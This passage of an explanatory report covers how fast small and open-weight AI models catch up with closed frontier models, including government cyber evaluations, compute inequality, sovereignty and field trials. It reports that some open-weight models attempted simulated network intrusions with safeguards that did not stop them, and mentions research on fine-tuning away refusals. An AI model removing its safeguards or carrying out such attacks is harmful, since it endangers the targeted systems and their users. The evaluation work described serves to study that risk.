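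A cruder method is to ask a small model the same question many times. Roberts and colleagues gave models of different sizes equal budgets for training and for inference, so the smaller ones got more attempts. On a set of simple reasoning problems, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters had about 27 attempts and found the right answer 58% of the time. The best conventionally trained model, with 901 million parameters, had only enough budget for one attempt and was right 18% of the time.

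That comparison overstates the small model's ability, because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. In practice, a person or program has to pick out the correct answer, which is easy for code that a program can test and hard for medical advice. All the models were also tiny by current standards. A model also can't work out an arbitrary fact it never stored, however long it reasons.

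### How fast small models catch up

Puri measured how much better training methods, taken together, have reduced the size a model needs to reach a given score. He took the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and averaged six benchmarks for each. For each date, he selected the models that beat a certain average and noted the size below which the smallest quarter fell. For an average of 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year. He measured size in parameters, not gigabytes, so the fourfold memory reduction from 4-bit quantisation is additional.

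The trend says less about today's best models than it first appears to. The paper is from January 2026, but its data seem to date from around May 2025. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, and the tenfold figure applies to models well below that. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks. Another weakness is that the result depends on who submits models. If hobbyists upload hundreds of fine-tuned small models, the measured size falls even when nobody has built a smaller model that can do the job. (Puri goes on to estimate how much hardware various harmful campaigns would need.)

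Epoch AI examined how long it takes for the best performance available anywhere to reach a single gaming card. Using data up to August 2025, it found that an RTX 5090, priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Longterm Wiki's summary of the analysis gives a lag of six or seven months on three benchmarks with fixed questions and twelve months on LMArena, where people judge the answers. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, and the longer lag on LMArena is consistent with this.

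Whether a small model appears to match an older large one can depend on the test. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 in May 2025 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o from a year earlier on GPQA Diamond, by 61% to 49%, and equalled its 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the DeepSeek model would fit on many ordinary laptops. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, half the size, also scored 61% on GPQA Diamond but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, well below GPT-4o.

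Evidence from 2026 is thinner. Neoteric (2026), an unsigned blog, compares two models released within a week of each other in April on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on one graphics card, scored 77.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%. According to the blog, the gap was more than 25 points a year earlier. A single coding benchmark can't establish a general lag, but this one gives no sign that small models were falling further behind. With no limit on size, open-weight models were closer to the frontier, about four months behind on average in 2026 according to Epoch AI, though the largest need a server to run.

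## Who gains when AI becomes cheaper, and how soon do others catch up?

Cheaper training helps everyone who builds AI, but in different ways. People with small budgets can train models that only the biggest companies could afford a few years earlier, while those companies use the same improvements to build better ones. How long others take to catch up depends mainly on whether they must train a model themselves or can download one. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months, depending on the measure. Someone who trained a model alone for $1,000 would be years behind.

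### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues split the path from money to ability into two steps. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware price performance, f_h, determines how many operations that money buys, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs. Performance is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

and both functions improve over time. The combination is what they call compute efficiency. As an example of how fast it can rise, they cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

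As compute efficiency rises, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe applied them to the amount of data a model needs.

One way to see who gains is to imagine three groups: large investors who spend heavily to advance the frontier, secondary companies that spend much less, and individuals and academics who can afford very little. In this scenario, budgets stay constant, everyone has the same methods and chips, and nobody can use a model that someone else trained. A model acquires "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.

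The paper gives no figures for this scenario, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, so that compute efficiency rises 4.2-fold. Training a model with Capability X costs $420 million today. A large investor with $100 million gets there in one year, a company with $1 million in 4.2 years, and an individual with $1,000 in nine. The company's delay behind the large investor is

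lag = ln(ratio of budgets) / ln(annual improvement) = ln(100) / ln(4.2) ≈ 3.2 years

The table gives the lag for other budgets. Its last column replaces the factor of 3 with 16, the median in Scher's analysis of how fast followers have recently caught up.

| Follower's budget as a share of the leader's | Lag if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Lag if algorithms improve 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
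| 1/10 | 1.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 1/100 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1/1,000 | 4.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 1/100,000 | 8.0 years | 3.7 years |

By the time the company can afford Capability X, the large investor's unchanged $100 million pays for a training run a hundred times larger than X requires. The company can eventually afford any given capability, but if both budgets stay constant, it remains 3.2 years behind the investor indefinitely.

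### When a lead is worth having

The value of that lead depends on how much more useful a model becomes as its performance improves. Sometimes a small improvement brings a new ability. Language models trained with little compute struggle to write coherent sentences, but those trained with more are good enough to run a chatbot. The first company to pass such a threshold may have the market to itself until others can afford to follow. Smaller companies can respond by specialising, and several have built models that were weaker than GPT-4 overall but better in a niche such as finance.

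Other tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is now worth very little. The job itself can also set the ceiling, as with a voice controller that has to recognise only twenty commands and gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping them while the access effect keeps helping everyone else, so the gap closes. Leaders may still keep their customers, for example by building their model into software that people already use.

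A ceiling matters less where people compete directly. A trading firm with a marginally faster system can take profits that its rivals miss, and a lawyer needs a better argument than the other side's, however good both are. Pilz and colleagues call this zero-sum competition and expect that even a slight advantage will let large investors keep dominating it.

They apply the same reasoning to dangerous capabilities. Large investors may not notice they have developed one until after release. Because they stay ahead, they could use their stronger models defensively, for example to find software flaws before anyone with a weaker model does. Near a performance ceiling they lose that advantage in quality, but they can still run far more copies. In some fields neither advantage may be enough. Even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker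 predictor.

### Rising budgets, secret methods and released weights

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three simplifying assumptions holds in practice. The largest training budgets have grown quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. With a 4.2-fold improvement each year, a developer still spending $4.6 million would have needed about two more years to match GPT-4. If the leader doubles its spending every two years, the rate the paper cites, and a follower's budget stays flat, the follower needs about three months longer to match each year's frontier model than it needed for the previous year's.

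Followers also learn less about the leaders' methods than they used to. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4. New methods still spread when staff change jobs or another laboratory makes the same discovery, but that takes time. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than they cost outside customers.

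Releasing a model's weights has the opposite effect, and a much larger one. When Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone with suitable chips could run it, including people who could never have afforded to train it. Paid services and stolen weights also give people access to abilities they couldn't build. The framework is therefore a good guide to who can train a capable model, but not to who can use one.

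### Do cheap models converge on the frontier?

Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to keep their lead unless they hit a ceiling or returns diminish quickly. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) think returns already diminish quickly enough for others to catch up. A language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of its training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before.

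They compare two developers who both start with $1,000. The "meek" one never spends more, and the other increases its spending 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. After t years the difference between their models' errors is

gap = A × C0^(−α) × [(1.4 × 2.8)^(−αt) − (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^(−αt)]

where C0 is the starting compute of about 10^20 FLOP and A and α are constants from earlier scaling research, 1,070 and 0.155. With those values the gap grows to 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.03 after fifteen. By year ten the big spender is paying over 300,000 times as much for its small advantage. The timing depends heavily on α. An older estimate of 0.057 puts the peak at about ten years.

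The meek developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in error shrinks. On the same figures, its model is 4.8 years behind after ten years and 7.2 years behind after fifteen. The argument is that those years make less and less difference.

Whether that is true depends on what people want from a model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes all three earlier authors, proves that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, because both developers approach that limit. The gap persists on most measures without a limit. The paper gives the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap agent will eventually be good enough for this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible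 task and will always gain from a more expensive agent.

Whether others have caught up can therefore depend on how we measure what looks like the same ability. Chess programs may keep getting stronger with more compute, but a program on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans has no use for a stronger one. Someone who needs an extremely reliable model still needs much more compute, because halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much in training.

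Fogelson and colleagues think some dangerous capabilities resemble the chess example. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm is already possible, and further improvement adds little. Developers with small budgets will eventually reach that level. For other kinds of misuse, further improvement still matters, either because it lets an attacker hit more targets at once or because the attacker has to outdo a defender who also has AI.

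The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, though some convergence was inevitable because the benchmark has a maximum score. But when they used a model's size as a rough stand-in for its training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument covers reinforcement learning, which can teach a model skills that go beyond predicting human text.

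### Why efficiency may raise spending

If the leaders used better methods to cut their spending, followers could keep up more easily. Many commentators predicted such cuts after DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, but an essay from Epoch AI argues that greater efficiency will probably increase total spending on compute.

Others had made the same prediction from the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. The essay calls this analogy misleading. Better fuel economy has mostly saved drivers money, whereas more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it. Whether spending on AI rises depends on how readily buyers replace other things with it as it gets cheaper. If AI can do work that companies now pay people to do, a lower price could move a lot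 of spending from wages to compute. The performance effect gives developers another reason to spend, because a large training run produces a better model than it would have before.

The history of AI fits this account, since spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. That doesn't prove efficiency caused the rise, because companies might have spent more anyway once they had products to sell. The history of computing as a whole supports the argument less well. American spending on computing infrastructure grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP by 2000, then fell as a share of GDP even though computers kept getting cheaper. The essay accepts that AI could follow the same path if most people have a model that is good enough for them.

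Who gains depends partly on the type of improvement. According to the essay, DeepSeek's architecture changes should also help the largest training runs, which gives the leaders a reason to spend more. Distillation mostly helps followers reproduce what already exists.

### How far behind are open-weight models on cyber tasks?

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The most careful public measurement covers hacking and comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

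Part of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. Eighteen are suited to someone with a technical background but little experience of security, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and eight to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

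The institute also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek's was further behind on this longer task.

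Open-weight models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed.

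Safeguards made little difference to the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but not consistently enough to get in the way.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI gives less weight to its network results than to the short tasks, because it has only a few such networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns that the figure can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

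*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave an early answer later in July. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's new model days before the company was due to publish its weights. They used the simulated network and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The table adds the leading models' overall score from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

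| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model ran its own code on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model the two institutes had tested on these tasks, but it was still far behind the best closed models. It completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for those models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone gave it initial access. They called the results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the public would get less help from those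 models than the table suggests.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have distilled Kimi K3 from Claude and so had few good examples of hacking to train on, because Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests. Nobody has tested this, and any such obstacle did not last long. By late September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it had a strong ability to build complete attacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's independent estimate from October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is only slightly longer. It compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. That index and UK AISI's tasks are different measures,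 so the two lags aren't strictly comparable, but together they give little reason to think that the gap kept narrowing after the summer.

### The lag across other abilities

The lag has been somewhat shorter on general ability. Epoch AI once put the average at three months, and its figure for 2026 is four. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

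These averages may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, so the longer figure is probably closer to what users would notice on unfamiliar work.

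The most recent figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
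| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

The table shows no clear trend, and the lag depends on how recently someone released a strong open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind than the table shows.

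A lag in months also doesn't measure how much less capable the trailing model is. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on general ability when its weights came out, yet it completed none of the hardest attacks on ExploitBench, while the leading models averaged 20. Just after a large advance at the frontier, a model only a few months behind may be unable to do something dangerous that the leading models can do.

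### Months for a laboratory, years for an individual

All these lags are between organisations that can afford large training runs. In the formula above, a rival four months behind has between a third and two-thirds of the leader's budget, depending on how fast algorithms improve. A company that keeps up with a smaller budget than that must have better methods or be learning from the leader's models, for example through distillation.

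An individual with a $1,000 budget would be about four to eight years behind a $100 million training run. The lag may be even longer, because some of the biggest algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. It would also keep growing as long as the leaders kept raising their budgets.

Few individuals need to train a model from scratch, however. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters fill the memory of eighteen 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, but a small company could rent those. Using a hosted model can also be very cheap. UK AISI puts the cost of a long DeepSeek run at $1.19. Models small enough to run on a gaming card have taken 6 to 12 months to catch up.

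How long most people wait depends on whether a few companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon, keep publishing their best weights. If they all stopped, everyone could keep the models they had already downloaded, but anyone who wanted a better one would have to pay for a closed service or wait years for training costs to fall far enough.

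## What does cheap, downloadable AI give people who lack computing power?

A downloadable model lets a hospital, university or small government use a model it could never have paid to train. The user can run it privately, adapt it, and keep using it if the supplier stops offering it. Field trials in Kenya and Nigeria suggest that AI of this quality can help, though unevenly. Those trials used hosted closed models, so they are only indirect evidence for the benefits of downloadable ones. Hardware, electricity and skilled staff remain scarce in many of the places that could benefit most.

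### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The remaining 18% went to the rest of the world, where nearly four-fifths of people live. The American share is still rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site reporting on the same research. China's share is larger when measured in chips, at about 18%, but many of those chips are slower models. The estimates come mainly from customs records, which show where a chip went but not who rents it.

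*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, surveyed where people can rent AI chips from nine cloud companies with about 70% of the global market. The companies had 225 "cloud regions", or clusters of large data centres, and 132 of these had AI chips, ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. Those 132 were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips better suited to running them. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. An earlier paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, called countries with training chips the "Compute North", those with only the other kind the "Compute South", and everywhere else the "Compute Desert".

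A count of regions doesn't show how much they differ in size. The European Union has 27 regions with AI chips, the United States 26 and China 22, but the United States has received about seven times as much compute as China. The survey also leaves out smaller local cloud companies, so a country in the "desert" may have some chips of its own.

A developer in Nairobi can rent a chip in Frankfurt, so a lack of local chips matters most to people who can't send their data abroad, struggle to pay in dollars, or don't want an essential service to depend on a foreign company.

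The gap between companies and universities is just as wide. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips and its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. Even an impressive university cluster of 1,000 H100s has only about 0.006% of that total. If growth continues at that rate and the university buys no more chips, its share will shrink by more than two-thirds every year.

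This gap has been growing for more than a decade. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, examined 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. They found that large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at these conferences after deep learning took off in 2012. Their text analysis suggested that other universities fell behind because they lacked computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that academic-only teams had become less common in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers build on. They worry that influential models will get less independent scrutiny as a result.

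The gap widened even though researchers published many of the important methods of those years, because most universities lacked the machines to use them. Publishing a trained model helps more, since anyone who downloads it also benefits from the compute used to train it. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, would take one H100 about 390,000 hours at half its peak speed, but the trained model can run on a decent laptop.

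### What a downloaded model offers

Only some of the advantages people often list for open-weight models depend on running the model on one's own machine.

| | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model on a rented server | Small open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works offline | No | No | Yes |
| Who handles the data | The provider | The hosting company | Only the user |
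| User can change the weights | Only through the provider's fine-tuning service, if it has one | Yes | Yes, if the machine is powerful enough |
| Supplier can withdraw it | Yes | The host can, but the user can move the model elsewhere | No |
| Hardware to buy | None | None | A good laptop or gaming PC |

**Price.** Several companies can host the same open-weight model and compete for customers, which is one reason these models tend to be cheap. Running one at home often costs more than using a hosted copy. A $2,500 gaming card that lasts three years costs about $2.30 a day, before electricity and the rest of the computer. At $1 per million tokens, the same money buys about 2,300 hosted answers of 1,000 tokens each. A clinic that asks fifty questions a day would pay far less for the hosted model, while a large school system might be better off with its own hardware. For someone who already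 owns a suitable laptop, a local model costs almost nothing extra.

**Privacy and offline use** are the strongest reasons to run a model locally. A rural clinic can keep patient notes in the building and keep using the model when the internet connection fails. Local models could accurately answer 71% of queries in 2025, up from 23% in 2023, according to a Stanford study cited in a Foreign Affairs essay. They still failed on the other 29%, and a user without an internet connection may have no easy way to spot the wrong answers. The smallest models, which fit on a cheap phone, also do worse than those that need a laptop.

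**Local languages.** Hosted services usually charge by the token, and the software that splits text into tokens tends to break words in less common languages into more pieces. If a sentence takes three times as many tokens in Amharic as in English, it costs three times as much. With the weights in hand, a local team can change how the model splits text and train it further on its own language. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes

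6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP

which one H100 at half its peak speed could do in under three hours. That is about 1/150,000 of the compute Meta used for the original model. Finding 100 million tokens of good text, and people to check what the model then writes, could take the team months.

A downloaded model stays the same until the user replaces it. A provider can update or retire a hosted model at any time, and a school or clinic that has tested one version then has to test the next. The drawback of a downloaded model is that its flaws also remain until the user installs a newer version.

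**Research.** Some studies are impossible without the weights. A researcher tracing how a model represents a concept has to read the numbers passing between its layers, and one testing whether fine-tuning removes a model's refusals has to be free to fine-tune it. Both studies can be done on a few chips. Open weights therefore ease the problem Besiroglu and colleagues raised, but only for models whose developers release them. The most capable models are closed, so outsiders can study them only as far as their developers allow.

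Smaller developers can also build good models themselves. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI that gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The comparison somewhat overstates Olmo's advantage, because xAI seems to have used an unusually large amount of compute for what Grok 4 can do. The Allen Institute also has far more money and engineers than a typical university department.

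### Trials in Kenya and Nigeria

These are things people could do with such a model. A few randomised trials have measured how AI help affects people in lower-income countries.

The least encouraging of these studies took place in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners a cheap adviser based on GPT-4, which they could message through WhatsApp. The others received an ordinary business guide. Over five months the adviser made no difference on average, but it widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by roughly 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been struggling did 8 to 10% worse.

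A Nigerian trial had better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, reports on a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, also based on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. Pupils offered the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 higher on the English part alone. These are large gains for six weeks, but the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional hours with a teacher. Girls gained more than boys, and pupils who started with better marks gained more than those who started behind.

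In Nairobi, Korom and colleagues tested an OpenAI model at 15 primary-care clinics run by Penda Health. The model checked clinicians' notes during visits and flagged possible errors. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. However, patients did not report significantly better recoveries, and the clinics had to coach staff to act on the warnings. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent repeat would be useful.

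None of these trials tested a downloadable model, but open-weight models have since matched GPT-4 and GPT-4o on many English-language tests, and some of them are small enough to run on one computer. A clinic could probably now get similar help without sending its notes abroad, though good benchmark scores don't guarantee that a small model can handle hurried notes or a mixture of English and Swahili.

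There is much more evidence that people adopt open-weight models than that they benefit from them. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) say the spread of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries depend on which others, and they urge governments to find out in detail how people use the models. You can't tell from a download count whether the user was a hospital or a hobbyist who tried the model once.

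### The sovereignty argument

In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's hosted model Claude Fable 5. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, advertising that any business could download and run it anywhere. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The US government later reversed the restriction, but foreign customers had seen that they could lose access to a hosted service for reasons that had nothing to do with them.

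A government that runs schools, courts or hospitals on a foreign company's model depends on that company and on the government that regulates it. If it has the weights and its own chips, nobody else can switch the model off. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that countries increasingly see open-weight models as the most practical way to avoid depending on one supplier. They can host the models themselves, adapt them and usually run them for less. CNAS wants the United States to include American open-weight models in the AI packages it promotes abroad, because customers may otherwise choose Chinese ones. The models would first have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities.

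Governments mean different things by sovereignty. Delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that defined it as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. Britain's AI minister has described it as having enough leverage to be sure of access. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses a framework that divides sovereignty into control over data, compute, models and rules, each a matter of degree. Open weights help mainly with control over models.

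Downloadable models do much less to make up for a lack of computing power. Hawkins and colleagues ask where the data centres are, who owns them, and who makes their chips. Many countries have data centres on their soil, but foreign companies own them. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a few European countries had domestically owned data centres on home soil. Even these countries mostly use chips made in Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* calls complete self-sufficiency practically impossible.

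Critics say free weights can create a new dependency. A September 2026 Lawfare essay compares the weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter telecoms markets. Ethiopia, its main example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The essay argues that weights are useless without chips, software and services, and that the supplier can make its money by selling those. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes a similar warning about countries coming to rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems.

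The comparison with telecoms is only partly convincing. Switching mobile networks means replacing equipment across a country, while a ministry can run Qwen on Nvidia chips this year and switch to a model from Mistral or Google the next. It would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, but that costs far less than new masts. The warning applies better to a country that accepts a whole package of chips, data centres and models from one supplier, whether Chinese or American.

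The more immediate problem is that developers may stop releasing new models. In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls that could restrict such releases. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says restrictions could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own industry. The consensusdrift blog post *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* also describes signs of tighter supply from Meta and Alibaba, and notes that Japan, India, Germany and South Korea are training models from scratch.

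Open weights therefore do much more to protect a service that already works than to keep a country near the frontier. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", which means working out where a country depends on others and making sure it has more than one supplier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a bolder plan, in which middle powers use open models to build an alternative to the American and Chinese systems, but argues that it could work only if those countries agreed on standards and pooled their purchasing.

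Keeping everything in one country also has risks. In 2021 a fire at a data centre in Strasbourg destroyed data belonging to thousands of customers. More recently, Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the region, and CNAS says rules that kept data inside the country had limited the use of backups abroad. Model weights are easy to copy to several places, but patient and bank records are harder because the laws meant to protect them may forbid storing copies abroad.

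### Servers, electricity and skills

Kimi K3 fills eighteen data-centre chips, which in practice would mean three servers with eight chips each. Each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and draws up to about 10 kilowatts. Running all three at full power for a year would take about 260,000 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. A ministry or a group of universities could share that cost among thousands of users, but a village school would have to use a much smaller model or a hosted one, perhaps with a subsidy.

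Cheap local electricity wouldn't reduce the cost of computing by much. In the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) examined whether energy-rich developing countries could export compute, and concluded that stable regulation, trust and access to finance mattered more than cheap power. Lokshin modelled the cost of producing compute in 85 countries and found that it varied by only 12 to 20%, because most of the cost is hardware that sells at world prices. An hour of computing therefore costs about as much to produce in a poor country as in a rich one, although local budgets are many times smaller.

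Low prices don't guarantee reliable access. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that weak grids, water shortages and poor connections can prevent a region from deploying AI however good its software is. Small models avoid some of these problems because they can run on a laptop, which can keep working during a power cut and needs no cooling water. A country that wants its own large data centre still faces them, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that the centre competes with local people for electricity, water and land.

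Someone also has to install the model, secure it, test it in the local language and notice when it is wrong. Users of an open-weight model must do nearly all of this work themselves, whereas the provider of a hosted service does part of it for them. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that even academic machine-learning groups may lack engineers who know the hardware. A district hospital is unlikely to have such an engineer. Rio could build on Qwen because, as a large city, it has technical staff, while Honduras launched its national AI platform through its state telecoms company and a Californian firm.

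The gains may therefore go first to better-off people and institutions within poorer countries. In the Kenyan and Nigerian trials, the stronger businesses and pupils gained most, even though everyone in the treatment group had the same tool. Users of a downloadable model also need suitable hardware and the skill to set it up, which would tend to widen the gap. A government that wants poorer users to benefit will probably have to pay for training and support as well as the model. The Nigerian programme had a teacher in the room, and the Nairobi clinics had to coach their staff before the warnings did much good.

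## What harm do small and downloadable models add?

Downloadable models have clearly made it easier to create fake sexual images of real people. By 2026 some were also good enough at hacking to help criminals with work that a closed service would often block, though investigators can rarely tell which attacks depended on them. The evidence is weaker for fraud and influence campaigns, where cheap models can produce the material but nobody has shown that they increase the damage. For biological weapons, researchers have little evidence beyond test scores.

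### Added risk, compared with what?

A criminal who uses a downloaded model might have managed just as well with a search engine or a closed chatbot. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore focus on marginal risk, the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. They propose six steps for assessing it:

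1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
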